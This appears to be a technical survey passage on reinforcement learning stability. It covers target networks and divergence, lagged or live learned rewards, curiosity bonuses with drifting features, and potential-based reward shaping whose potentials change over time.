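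Learning can converge if the data include the second state. Suppose that state leads back to itself 90% of the time and otherwise ends the episode. Asadi and colleagues' formula guarantees convergence if fewer than about 39% of the updates are on the first state. Learning would still diverge if the updates were split evenly between the two states. A learner following the actual process would spend only about 9% of its updates on the first state, since each episode visits the second state ten times on average.

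Another remedy is a ridge penalty, which adds ½ηw² to the loss and pulls the weight towards zero. The fully fitted weight becomes 1.9w̄/(1 + η), so the factor multiplying w̄ is below 1 for any η above 0.9. The target network isn't needed for this stability, because the live update becomes stable at the same threshold.

The penalty pulls the weight toward zero, which is the correct value in this example. When the correct weight isn't zero, the penalty can badly distort the answer. For example, if a state leads back to itself with a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.9, its true value is 10, but a learner with one feature equal to 1 and a ridge penalty of 1 would settle at 1/(1 − 0.9 + 1), or about 0.91.

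### What the convergence proofs require

The example diverges because its fully fitted update, the result of training to completion on each frozen target, is itself unstable. Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, turn this observation into a condition that covers nonlinear networks and off-policy data. Let F be the largest factor by which a fully fitted update can multiply the error, and T the same factor for an ordinary update with no delay. Let q be the share of the fitting error that one gradient step leaves behind. With k updates between copies, the error grows or shrinks per copy by at most

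C = q^(k−1) T + (1 + q^(k−1)) F

plus a contribution from noise. As k grows, C approaches F. If F is below 1, enough updates between copies will therefore bring C below 1 even when T is above it. With F = 0.85, T = 1.5 and q = 0.9, 28 updates are enough. If F is above 1, as in the two-state example, the bound never falls below 1.

The result assumes a constant, small enough step size, and the learner converges only to a neighbourhood of the solution. If the step sizes shrink to zero while k stays the same, the advantage disappears, because k tiny steps bring the network barely closer to each frozen target. Fellows and colleagues tested the theory on Baird's counterexample, a small problem with zero rewards on which ordinary off-policy learning diverges. With a step size of 0.01, the learner diverged when it copied the network every 1, 5 or 10 updates and converged when it copied the network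 every 500 or more.

They also prove that extra terms in the update can always make the fully fitted version stable without moving its resting point. One such term pulls the current network towards its copy and vanishes when the two agree. This term doesn't stabilise the two-state example, because a pull of strength μ changes the factor to (1.9 + μ)/(1 + μ), which is above 1 for every positive μ (1.09 for μ = 9). Their fuller scheme also mixes in updates with the two networks' roles swapped. In this example, it can reduce the factor below 1 only at settings where the gradient steps between copies diverge, so the learner never reaches the fitted weight.

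Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, accept a shift in the point where the weights settle in return for a stronger guarantee. Their method, for values that are linear in fixed features, combines a ridge penalty with an EMA whose rate becomes negligible compared with the learner's step size. It also clips the current weights to a bounded region before averaging them into the copy, then clips the copy to a bounded region. They prove that both sets of weights converge to a single regularised solution if the features are small enough relative to the penalty. The proof for Q-learning allows the target network to influence the policy that collects the data at every step, which the two-timescale theorem of Mahadevan and colleagues excluded.

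Zhang and colleagues note that, for a fixed policy, a large enough ridge penalty would ensure convergence without a target network. They found no comparable argument for Q-learning, where the best next action changes as the weights change. On Baird's counterexample, their method, which uses a target network, converged even without a penalty, while standard methods with a mild penalty but no target network diverged. They leave open when the penalty can be dropped, though the two-state example shows that it is sometimes necessary.

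Without such additions, guarantees are easiest to obtain when the data come from the policy being evaluated. *Target-Based Temporal-Difference Learning* (Lee and He, 2019) proves convergence in this setting for linear values with averaged and periodically copied targets. More generally, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) notes that target networks stabilise the path of the updates "but do not change their destination".

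Lee (2026), in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, gives conditions for convergence to the exact solution, with no clipping or penalty. As the values change, so does the best next action, and the learner switches between different linear updates. Lee measures the worst case with the joint spectral radius, the fastest long-run growth rate per step under any order of switching. A value below 1 guarantees convergence. For a fixed choice of next actions, K updates on a frozen target multiply the error by the matrix

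B + (I − αM)^K (I − B)

Here B is the effect of a fully fitted update, M is the average of the features' outer products over the data, and I is the identity matrix. The two-state formula is the special case B = 1.9 and M = 1. If α is less than 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of M, the second term vanishes as K grows, so periodic copying forms a bridge between live and fully fitted learning. Whether each end passes the test determines what Lee can guarantee:

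| Live update | Fully fitted update | Consequence for the copying period |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | Period 1 and all sufficiently long periods converge; some in between may fail the test |
| Fails | Passes | All sufficiently long periods converge |
| Passes | Fails | Period 1 converges; long periods fail the test |
| Fails | Fails | Only an intermediate period can pass |

A long period between copies can make learning diverge. If the second state's value in the two-state example is changed to −2w, the target becomes −1.9w̄. With a step size of 0.1, the live update multiplies w by 0.71 and converges quickly. Copying every 11 updates or fewer also converges. With 12 or more, w gets so close to −1.9w̄ between copies that it changes sign and grows in magnitude from one copy to the next.

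An EMA avoids this overshoot because it moves the copy only a small part of the way to each fitted value, like the partial retraining that stabilised the earlier loop with a gain of −9. In the sign-flipped example, an EMA with τ = 0.005 converges, while periodic copying with the same average delay of about 200 updates diverges. Lee proves that every sufficiently small positive τ works if the fully fitted update passes the test. An EMA can also work when that update fails the test, as it does in the sign-flipped example. If τ is zero, the copy never moves, so the network and its copy cannot converge to the solution from an arbitrary start.

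*Geometrically Averaged Hard Target Updates for Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) uses a weighted average over all possible copying periods instead of choosing one. Period m has weight (1 − λ)λ^(m−1), so λ = 0 gives live learning and λ close to 1 approaches fully fitted learning. The guarantees again depend on the stability of these two extremes.

### Deep networks and the cost of stale targets

These proofs mostly concern fixed features, whereas a deep network also learns its features. Learning them can help. When van Hasselt and colleagues added one trainable number to both features of the two-state example, the values first grew and then returned to zero.

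They also trained variants of the deep Q-network (DQN), an algorithm that learns to play Atari games, in more than 57,000 runs. Because the games' rewards were clipped and the discount factor was 0.99, no true value could exceed 100. Ordinary Q-learning produced estimates above this limit in 61% of runs. The share fell to 33% for a variant that chose the next action with a delayed copy of the network but took its value from the live network, and it was lower still for the two variants that took the value from the copy. Target networks therefore made these impossible estimates much less common in practice, though they don't guarantee stability in general. No run diverged without limit, and estimates that had passed a million typically came back below 100.

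This stability comes from using older information, which can slow learning. In a noise-free table with a discount factor of 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, Lee's formula gives an error after 1,000 updates of about 0.004% of its original size with live targets, 0.12% with a copy every 10 updates, and 35% with a copy every 100. Learning with live targets is already stable in this example, so the delay has no benefit.

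When samples are noisy, the best period between copies grows during training. *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (Weissmann, Aach and colleagues, 2026) proves this for tabular Q-learning. Each refresh multiplies the existing error by at most the discount factor γ and adds a new error from fitting the frozen target to a limited number of noisy samples. Early on, the existing error is large, so a rough fit is good enough and frequent copying saves time. Later, the fitting error dominates, and further progress requires more samples per copy. The best period grows in proportion to γ^(−2n/3), where n is the number of refreshes so far, so with γ = 0.99 it doubles about every 103 refreshes. A constant period needs more samples by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the desired accuracy.

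This is a reason to increase the copy's lag as training proceeds, but it depends on the values converging to a fixed point. If the policy or reward keeps changing, an old copy can have errors that more samples won't correct.

Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026), in *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, measured how stale targets affect deep Q-learning. On four small Atari-like games, lengthening the interval between copies from 1,000 to 10,000 steps reduced the score, averaged over training, by 22.6%. Their remedy still uses the copy's targets but selects which transitions to train on. The learner draws twice as many transitions as it needs, computes a target for each from both the copy and the live network, and trains on the half where the two targets agree most closely. With this selection, lengthening the interval by the same amount reduced the score by only about 2%. On ten Atari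 games, selection raised the peak score by a median of 38% and increased training time by about 3%.

The selection works partly because the live network's parameters are usually closer to the next copy than the current copy's are. This was true in 97.8% of the snapshots that Pleiss and colleagues took between refreshes. When the two networks give opposite directions for an update, the next refresh will probably reverse it. Even when the directions match, they can be wrong, because both networks come from the same parameters and can share their errors.

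A full copy also doubles the memory that the value network needs. In *Bridging the performance-gap between target-free and target-based reinforcement learning*, Vincent, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) copy only the last linear layer and apply it to the live network's features. On 15 Atari games, removing the target network from a basic DQN cut its score over the course of training by 60%. Restoring only the frozen last layer narrowed the gap to 18%. With layer normalisation, which rescales the activations inside the network, removing the target network lowered the score by only 10%, and a version with a chain of ten output layers, in which each layer after the first learns from the one before, scored 6% higher than the full target network.

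In the terms used for rewards, this method combines a frozen readout with live features. Vincent and colleagues measured how much each training update changed the targets. The targets moved less than with no copy, but they still moved, whereas a full copy would have kept them fixed. A reward built this way would also drift.

### What carries over to rewards

A value target includes an actual reward at every step, which anchors the estimate. If the copy wrongly values the earlier state at 50 instead of 10, with a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.9, the next fully fitted estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 50 = 46, and the one after is 42.4. The error shrinks by 10% per refresh, falling from 40 to about 0.2 after 50 refreshes.

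A reward read from the learner's own features may have no such outside term. Let m be the score of one fixed behaviour, and suppose that each refresh of the reader changes it to

m′ = ρm + e + disturbance

where ρ is the share of the old score that carries over and e is the contribution of outside evidence, such as human labels, expert demonstrations or checked answers. For the single-state value estimate, ρ is the discount factor and e is the environment's reward. For a reward from the learner's own features, nothing about the problem fixes either number.

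If ρ is 1 and e is zero, every disturbance stays in the score. Independent disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.01 per refresh give the score a standard deviation of 0.1 after 100 refreshes, and it keeps growing. With ρ = 0.95, the standard deviation levels off at about 0.03. The difference is larger if training pushes the score upwards on average. A mean increase of 0.01 per refresh adds 1.0 over 100 refreshes when ρ is 1, but never more than 0.2 when ρ is 0.95.

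Another problem is that when ρ is below 1 and there is no outside evidence, the reward settles but collapses, so it no longer distinguishes between behaviours. If two behaviours start with scores of 0.8 and 0.2 and ρ is 0.95, the difference between them falls from 0.6 to about 0.05 after 50 refreshes.

An anchor doesn't guarantee stability either. The two-state example with values w and 2w has an outside reward at every step, and it still diverges. If that reward is 1 instead of 0, each refresh sets w = 1.9w̄ + 1, which has a resting point at about −1.1. The anchor determines where the resting point is, but the gain is still 1.9, so a learner that starts from zero moves away from that point, through 1, 2.9 and 6.51.

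Putting more outside reward in the target can also weaken the loop. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that unrealistic values were less common when the target summed several steps of actual reward before using the network's own estimate. With a discount factor of 0.99, using ten steps instead of one reduces the weight on that estimate from 0.99 to about 0.90. For a learned reward, the equivalent is to give outside evidence more weight relative to the model's own scores each time the reader is refitted.

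Permanent freezing also distorts value estimates, but it keeps a reward function fixed. If the copy in the single-state example stays at zero, the learned value of the state is 1 instead of 10, because it includes only the next step's reward. If the reader is permanently frozen, the policy can still exploit the reward function but can't change it.

### Frozen, lagged and live readers

| | Frozen reader | Lagged reader | Live reader |
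|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | None, if the readout is frozen too | Follows the live reader's drift after a delay | Immediate |
| Staleness | Grows throughout training | Limited by the copying period or EMA rate | None from delay |
| Coverage of new behaviour | Only what the reader generalises to | Improves after a delay, if the live reader's does | Can improve, given informative data |

Designers face this choice with delayed copies of reward models, EMA copies of language models that serve as teachers, frozen encoders for shaping rewards, and probes on frozen copies of a policy.

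A lagged copy of the network smooths out rapid fluctuations in the reward. If the score of a fixed behaviour swings up and down every 50 updates, an exponential moving average (EMA) of the scores with a rate of 0.005 shrinks the swings to about 4% of their original size, but it leaves swings that take 5,000 updates at about 97%. Averaging the network's parameters has a similar effect if the scores are roughly linear in the parameters over the range that the EMA covers.

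A lagged copy delays a steady trend but doesn't remove it. If the live score of a fixed behaviour rises by 0.001 per update, the EMA score soon rises at the same rate and trails by about 0.2. After 1,000 updates, the live score has risen by 1.0 and the EMA score by about 0.8. The lag delays the rise by about 200 updates and offers no further protection. If a policy is steering its reward through the reader's features, a lagged copy will probably delay it by a similar amount.

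Periodic copying and EMAs also differ in when the drift changes the reward. With a copy every 1,000 updates, the same trend gives a constant reward between copies and a jump of 1.0 at each copy. Behaviours are easier to compare fairly between copies because the same rule scores all of them. After a jump, however, the critic's value estimates and any stored rewards are still based on the old rule. An EMA avoids the jumps, but rewards from different updates are never on exactly the same scale.

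Lag can also make exploitation worse. The policy trains on a fixed reward between refreshes, and a longer period gives it more time to learn to exploit that reward's flaws. Pleiss and colleagues' check might help. Engineers could score new behaviour with both the live and the delayed reader and look for cases where the two disagree. As with value targets, agreement wouldn't show that either score was right.

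The main argument against freezing a reader at the start of training is that its features suit the behaviour present at that point, so its scores for very different behaviour may mean little. A live reader is exposed to the new behaviour, but exposure alone doesn't train it to distinguish good behaviour from bad. In the two-state example, visits to the second state restored stability because they provided information about what happened next, including when the episode ended. A reader that adapts to the policy's latest outputs without new labels or outcomes gets no comparable correction. DeepSeekMath retrains its reward model on the policy's recent answers, and the benefit likewise depends on reliable judgements of those answers.

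## Do changing features harm curiosity rewards?

In some tasks, rewards are so rare that a policy acting at random never finds one. Designers then often add an exploration bonus, a second reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. When the input is an image, they usually compute the bonus from a network's features, and many methods keep training that network while the policy explores.

### Curiosity as prediction error

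A common bonus, called curiosity, rewards the policy for transitions that a learned model predicts badly. This causes problems when the model predicts raw images. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze. The model can't predict each leaf's pixels, so its error never fades, and the policy could keep earning reward by watching leaves that are irrelevant to its task.

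Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) makes its predictions in a learned feature space instead. An encoder φ turns each state into features. An inverse model receives the features of two successive states, φ(s) and φ(s′), and predicts the action that led from one to the other. Training the encoder on this task favours features that reveal the effects of the policy's actions, and gives it no reason to represent the leaves. A forward model then receives φ(s) and the action and produces a forecast of the next features, φ̂(s′). The bonus is the size of its error:

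r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here η sets the scale of the bonus. Suppose there is only one feature and η is 2. If the next state's feature is 1.0 and the forecast is 0.6, the bonus is 0.16. After training improves the forecast to 0.9, the bonus falls to 0.01.

The inverse model also constrains the features. If the encoder gave every state the same features, the forward model would predict them perfectly and the bonus would vanish, but the inverse model could no longer distinguish between actions.

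### Two reasons for the bonus to change

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) identifies two sources of non-stationarity in the curiosity reward. The first is that the forward model improves during training, which is intended because the bonus for visiting a place should disappear as the place becomes familiar. The second is that the features change as the encoder learns. This change serves no purpose in the reward, and the paper recommends minimising it.

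In the example, further training of the encoder might move the next state's feature from 1.0 to 1.3. The forecast of 0.9 is then wrong by 0.4, and the bonus returns to 0.16 for a transition that the policy has made many times.

The harm from changing features depends on how fast the feature network changes and how fast the forward model learns. Suppose the feature moves by δ in the same direction at every update, and the forward model removes a share κ of its current error each time. The error then settles at δ/κ, the same kind of lag between a fast and a slow learner that appears in two-timescale theory. With δ = 0.01 and κ = 0.1, the error is 0.1, and the bonus, which is the squared error, stays at 0.01 for as long as the feature keeps moving. Halving the feature's speed cuts the bonus to 0.0025. If the feature moves by the original amount but in a random direction each time, the average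 bonus is only about 0.0005. Steady drift is thus worse than random movement of the same size, and if features drift faster in some familiar places than in others, the bonus can attract the policy to those places.

### Four kinds of features compared

Burda and colleagues trained policies on curiosity alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, usually with three runs each. They used the game score only for evaluation. They also hid the signal that an episode had ended, because an agent can score well in some games just by avoiding that signal.

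"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" compares raw pixels, a fixed random network, the encoder of a variational autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images), and inverse-dynamics features like those in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM). It evaluates them on whether they are stable, compact (few numbers, little irrelevant detail) and sufficient (nothing important missing).

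| Features | Stable | Compact | Sufficient | Result with curiosity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | Yes | No | Yes | Poor throughout |
| Fixed random network | Yes | Maybe | Maybe | Beat a randomly acting agent in 70% of Atari games |
| Variational autoencoder | No | Yes | Yes | No better than random or inverse-dynamics features, and somewhat unstable |
| Inverse dynamics | No | Yes | Maybe | Beat a randomly acting agent in 75% of Atari games |

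Inverse-dynamics features did better than random features in 55% of the Atari games, or about 26 of 48. If the two were equally good, inverse dynamics would still get a lead at least this large by chance about a third of the time.

The learned features had a clearer advantage on new levels of Super Mario Bros. After training on Level 1-1, policies with either kind of features had a head start on Level 1-2, which looks similar. Only the policy with inverse-dynamics features had one on Level 1-3, which has a night-time colour scheme. The evidence comes from one game and two pairs of levels, and Burda and colleagues call for more analysis before generalizing.

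"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" suggests that random features do well partly because they give the forward model a fixed target. Its comparison can't confirm this, because the feature sets differ in content as well as stability. Pixels don't change during training either, and they did worst. Inverse-dynamics features, which do change, performed about as well as random features. This could mean that the changes are harmless, or that they hurt performance about as much as the features' better content helped it.

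Training an encoder first and then freezing it would help separate the two effects, but representative images aren't available until the policy has explored. A randomly acting agent mostly collects images from near its starting point, and an encoder trained on them may not suit the rest of the game.

### Keeping the features fixed

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) removes feature drift by freezing a randomly initialised network and training a second network to reproduce its output for each observation. The bonus is the second network's squared error, which is high for observations unlike those it has trained on. Because the frozen network's outputs stay fixed, the bonus for a given observation changes only as the second network learns, which is the intended effect.

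A frozen network can't adjust to the scale of its inputs, so its features may barely vary from one observation to the next. Burda and colleagues therefore normalised every input dimension. To control how quickly the bonus faded, they also kept the predictor's batch size constant when they collected experience from more copies of a game in parallel, so that the predictor wouldn't learn faster relative to the policy.

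On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards, random network distillation reached an average score of 8,152, compared with 2,497 for the same learner without a bonus. A version with a forward-dynamics bonus scored only 400. Both versions predicted the features of a fixed random network, so the gap between them isn't evidence against changing features. The forward-dynamics policy ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated an action at random, so near the doorway the forward model couldn't predict which room would come next, and the bonus never faded. Random network distillation avoids this problem because its target depends only on the current observation.

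A bonus with changing features can outperform one with fixed features. In *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2021) tested ICM, whose features keep changing, and random network distillation, whose features are fixed, on 11 small tasks. ICM had a higher average return on all 11 with each of two learning algorithms. On the easiest grid task, where the best possible return is 0.99, one of these algorithms averaged 0.87 with ICM and 0.06 with random network distillation. This shows that stable features don't guarantee good exploration, but it doesn't show that drift is harmless, because the two bonuses also pose different prediction problems.

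### Learning from a bonus that keeps changing

Other remedies let the bonus change but are meant to protect the policy from the effects. The simplest is reward normalisation. Both 2018 studies divide the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of its discounted sum. Once the estimate has caught up, this cancels a change in scale common to all bonuses but, like GRPO's normalisation, does not correct changes in their relative size. If drift raises a familiar transition's bonus from 0.01 to 0.25 while a new one earns 0.16, the familiar transition still has the larger bonus after normalisation.

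Normalisation can also counteract the intended fading of the bonuses. If every bonus falls by half and the estimate of their scale follows recent values, the normalised bonuses return to their earlier size. It is hard to judge how much normalisation helps on its own because designers usually combine it with other changes, such as larger batches. In Mario, increasing the number of parallel environments from 128 to 2,048 greatly improved exploration, and the policy discovered 11 levels.

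Another precaution is to learn separate value functions for the task reward and the bonus, since only the bonus changes during training. Burda and colleagues expected this to help random network distillation, but a single value function did slightly better when both returns stopped at the end of each episode.

#### Separate policies for exploration and the task

Schäfer and colleagues train two policies. The exploration policy receives the task reward plus the bonus and collects all the data. The task policy learns from the same data but receives only the task reward, so a change in the bonus can't alter its objective.

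The experiments used two kinds of task. In DeepSea, the policy must move right at every step to cross a grid and reach the goal. In Hallway, it must stop at a goal that may lie halfway along a corridor, while a novelty bonus encourages it to keep going. Ordinary training with a bonus was very sensitive to the bonus's weight, and small changes to that weight could determine whether the policy learned anything. Separate policies were generally more robust, and in some of the harder tasks they reached high returns in up to 40% fewer episodes.

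The gains weren't consistent. With a bonus based on visit counts and an actor-critic learner, separation raised the average return on one Hallway task from 0.55 to 0.70 but lowered it on a medium-sized DeepSea grid from 0.74 to 0.42. A version with Q-learning did well in DeepSea but mostly had negative returns in Hallway. Schäfer and colleagues attribute much of the instability to the task policy learning from off-policy data. Penalising the two policies for diverging made returns less variable.

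Visit counts use no learned features, so results with them reflect only the intended fading of the bonus. Schäfer and colleagues also varied the learning rate of the learned bonus models from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³, which strongly affected performance in Hallway. In ICM, however, a higher rate speeds up both the forward model's improvement and the drift of the features.

#### Showing the policy why the bonus changes

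A bonus may seem to change only because the policy's input is missing information. A count bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to a place, is 1 on the first visit and 0.5 on the fourth. A policy that observes only its location therefore receives different rewards for what looks like the same behaviour. If its input also includes the visit counts, the bonus is a fixed function of the input, and the counts change by a simple rule that the policy can learn to anticipate.

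*Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) applies this idea to several bonuses under the name Stationary Objectives For Exploration (SOFE). With the same count bonus, policies given the counts as input generally explored more of their mazes than policies without them. This also held for policies with a memory, which could in principle have tracked the counts without that input.

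SOFE had mixed results against separate policies on DeepSea. With Q-learning, SOFE averaged 0.42 on the largest grid, compared with 0.10 for the separate-policy version, but 0.78 on the second-smallest grid, compared with 0.95. With an actor-critic learner, SOFE did worse on four of the five grid sizes. Standard deviations were often around 0.3, so some of these differences may be noise.

SOFE also helped with a bonus that uses learned features. This bonus measures how unusual a state's features are compared with those seen earlier in the episode, which are summarised in a matrix. In mazes whose appearance changed every episode, policies reached the goal consistently only when their input included information from this matrix. But the encoder that produces the features also learns, and its weights aren't part of the input, so the policy still can't predict feature drift. Creus Castanyer and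 colleagues attribute the non-stationarity of ICM and random network distillation to changing network weights. A network can have millions of weights, too many to add directly to the policy's input.

#### Resetting the policy

A policy that has learned to visit an area must unlearn that habit when the bonus there fades. Merckling, Perrin-Gilbert and colleagues (2022), in *Exploratory State Representation Learning*, train two exploration policies side by side and periodically reset whichever has earned less bonus. They compare the full method with random actions and with a policy trained only to act unpredictably, so these comparisons don't show how much the resets contribute.

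One part of their bonus measures the squared distance between the features that the current network computes for a transition and those from a copy several updates older. The policy therefore receives more reward where the features are changing, on the theory that the network still has something to learn there. This could work well if the features eventually settle, but a network that kept changing without improving would also generate reward.

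### When self-predicted features collapse

ICM learns its features by predicting actions. Self-predictive learning dispenses with that outside target and trains a network to predict its own features of the next state. If Φ is the encoder and P the predictor, the loss is

‖P(Φ(s)) − Φ(s′)‖²

An encoder that gives every state the same features can reduce this loss to zero. If the loss also serves as the curiosity bonus, the bonus is zero everywhere. Unlike a value target, the loss includes no external reward to discourage this collapse.

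*Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo et al., 2022) shows that, in a simplified model, the features do not collapse if the predictor learns fast enough to always be optimal for the current features and no gradient flows into the target Φ(s′).

A process with two states shows how training a predictor can shrink the features it predicts. At each step, the process switches state with probability 0.9. Let the only feature be z in one state and −z in the other. The next feature is then −0.8 times the current one on average, so the best predictor multiplies by −0.8. Because the switches are random, its mean squared error is still 0.36z². If the gradient flows into the target, training can reduce this error by shrinking z, and z goes to zero. If the gradient stops at the target, training with the best predictor leaves z unchanged on average, because changing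 the prediction can't reduce the error. With a poor predictor, training can change z even when the gradient is stopped. For example, a predictor that multiplies by −1 overshoots the average, so training shrinks z.

The general proof is short. Write each state as a vector x with a 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere, so that its features are Φᵀx. Let e be the prediction error. For the best linear predictor, the error is uncorrelated with the features:

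Φᵀ E[x eᵀ] = 0

With a stopped gradient, the encoder changes at the rate

dΦ/dt = −2 E[x eᵀ] Pᵀ

Multiplying this by Φᵀ gives zero, so ΦᵀΦ never changes. This matrix determines the lengths of the feature vectors and the angles between them, so the features can rotate together but can't shrink or merge.

Tang and colleagues tested this on 100 randomly generated processes, each with two features that started at right angles. The features stayed nearly at right angles when both conditions held, but began to align when the gradient flowed into the target or noise corrupted the predictor.

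The theorem assumes linear features, a fixed policy and continuous updates. Tang and colleagues observed partial collapse when updates had a finite step size. The theorem also doesn't cover curiosity policies, because they change in response to the prediction error. Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't guarantee stable features, because they can still rotate. Rotation adds no prediction error in the theoretical model, where the predictor adjusts instantly, but a slower predictor would lag behind and generate a bonus for familiar transitions.

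### Experiments with moving targets

*BYOL-Explore* (Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, 2022) uses the same self-predictive loss to train the features and as the curiosity bonus. The targets come from a copy of the encoder whose parameters are an exponential moving average (EMA) of the encoder's. Each update gives the old average 99% of the weight, so the parameters it averages are about 100 updates old on average. No gradient flows through the targets. In one variant, Guo and colleagues froze the target network at its random initial parameters. The table shows scores on ten difficult Atari games, where 100 is human level and each game's score is capped at 100.

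| Method | Target of the prediction | Mean score | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL-Explore | Learned features from an EMA copy | 93.6 | 8 |
| BYOL-Explore, frozen target | Fixed random features | 6.8 | 0 |
| Random network distillation | Fixed random features | 78.3 | 6 |
| ICM | Live inverse-dynamics features | 57.4 | 4 |
| No bonus | None | 63.4 | 5 |

With a frozen target, the learner here scored far below one with no bonus. But freezing also replaced learned targets with random ones, so both the content of the targets and their drift changed. Random network distillation also uses fixed random features but did much better, so the frozen target can't be the whole explanation for the low score.

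Results on a set of 3-D tasks suggest that the content of the features matters. Both methods with random features matched the full version of BYOL-Explore on a task that mainly required moving around, but they failed on tasks that required using objects. Guo and colleagues argue that predicting random features encourages movement through space but not interaction with objects.

*What You Think is What You See* (2026), which uses curiosity to train agents that process images and text, compares live and lagged targets more directly. Replacing the EMA copy of its target encoder with the live network caused "significant instability and divergence" on a puzzle game and a navigation task. This changes the targets' content less than freezing does, because the targets in both versions come from a network that is still learning. However, a live target affects both how the features train and how the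 reward drifts, and either could have caused the failure.

*Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares fixed and learned features for a bonus based on the errors of several value predictors. Learned features did slightly better in the Atari games Breakout and Pong, but otherwise fixed features did about as well. The learned version also gave each predictor its own feature network instead of a shared one, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of drift either.

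*CURIO* (2026), a method that trains a language model while it searches for solutions to a problem, takes features from a snapshot of the policy that stays fixed for a whole round of training, so changes in the policy's features can affect the bonus only between rounds. It also records each prediction error before the predictor learns from that example, and treats the recorded value as a constant when it updates the policy.

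Existing results show that agents can explore well even when features drift, and that the content of the features can matter more than their stability. But no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary feature drift alone, so these results don't show how much better the same features would work if they were held fixed.

Researchers could test this by taking fixed random features and slowly rotating them during training. Rotation preserves all the information in the features and the distances between them, so only the forward model's target would move. Running the same learner at several rotation speeds, including zero, would directly measure how much harm the drift does.

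## Can a changing shaping term leave the best policy unchanged?

An exploration bonus is one kind of reward shaping, in which designers add a second reward to the task's own reward to speed up learning. The policy that earns the most combined reward may not be the one that does the task best. Bahrpeyma recounts a well-known case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for making progress towards a goal. The cyclist learned to ride in circles, because it gained reward when it moved towards the goal and lost nothing when it moved away.

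Potential-based shaping prevents the learner from gaining reward by moving back and forth, because the penalty for moving away equals the reward for moving back. It provably leaves the best policy unchanged if the potentials are fixed. The proof also works for potentials that keep changing, but only if the designer tracks which version of each potential the learner has already received.

### Why the added rewards cancel

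In the scheme of Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, each state s has a number Φ(s), called its potential. A step from s to s′ earns the added reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting, a step from a potential of 1 to a potential of 3 earns 2, and the step back costs 2. Over an episode that visits the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted sum of the added rewards is

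[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))]

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, once with a plus sign on arrival and once with a minus sign on departure. These pairs cancel, so the sum "telescopes" to

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. If the task ends, the designer must make sure the final potential doesn't depend on what the policy did, usually by setting it to zero in every end state. All policies then lose the same amount, Φ(s₀), so their ranking stays the same. By the same argument, shaping lowers the optimal value of every action in any later state s by Φ(s), so the best action there stays the same.

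Potentials must be zero at end states, or shaping can change which policy is best. Suppose a maze has two exits with task rewards of 10 and 8, and a network gives them potentials of 0 and 3. Without discounting, the totals become 10 and 11 (minus the same starting potential), so the worse exit looks better. Bahrpeyma points out that learned potentials don't become zero at the end by themselves, so engineers have to set them to zero there.

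Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of added reward for transitions can make a worse policy look best in some environment, unless the designer assumes more about it. The form above is therefore the safe choice for a designer who doesn't know how the environment behaves.

### Potentials that change before the agent leaves

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the result to potentials that change over time. Their added reward is

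F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s, and t′ is the time at which it arrived in s′. The potential that the agent gained on arriving in a state must be the one it loses on leaving, even if the state's potential has changed in the meantime. Each pair then cancels as before, and the sum depends only on the starting potential and the final one.

For example, an undiscounted episode might have three states, with potentials of 1 at the start, 2 in the middle and 0 at the end. While the agent is in the middle state, training raises that state's potential to 5.

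| Potential subtracted on leaving the middle state | First step | Second step | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one it had on arrival | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0 − 2 = −2 | −1 |
| The current one | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0 − 5 = −5 | −4 |

The correct sum is −1, the negative of the starting potential. The other sum is too low by 3, which is exactly how far the middle potential drifted. In general, if the potential of the k-th state changes by dₖ between arrival and departure, the sum is wrong by

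−(d₀ + γd₁ + γ²d₂ + …)

The error can change which policy is best because it depends on which states a policy visits; an error that was the same for every policy would leave their ranking unchanged. Suppose the route through the middle state earns a task reward of 10, while another route earns 8 and passes only through states with stable potentials. The faulty sum gives totals of 6 and 7, so the worse route scores higher. The error also tends to discourage good discoveries. If the potential estimates how promising a state is, it rises when the learner finds that the state is better than expected, and the faulty sum then penalises the visit.

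This mistake is easy to make because the natural implementation evaluates both potentials with the current network at every step. Engineers can avoid it by saving the potential computed on arrival in a state and subtracting that saved value at the next step, or by keeping the network fixed until the episode ends.

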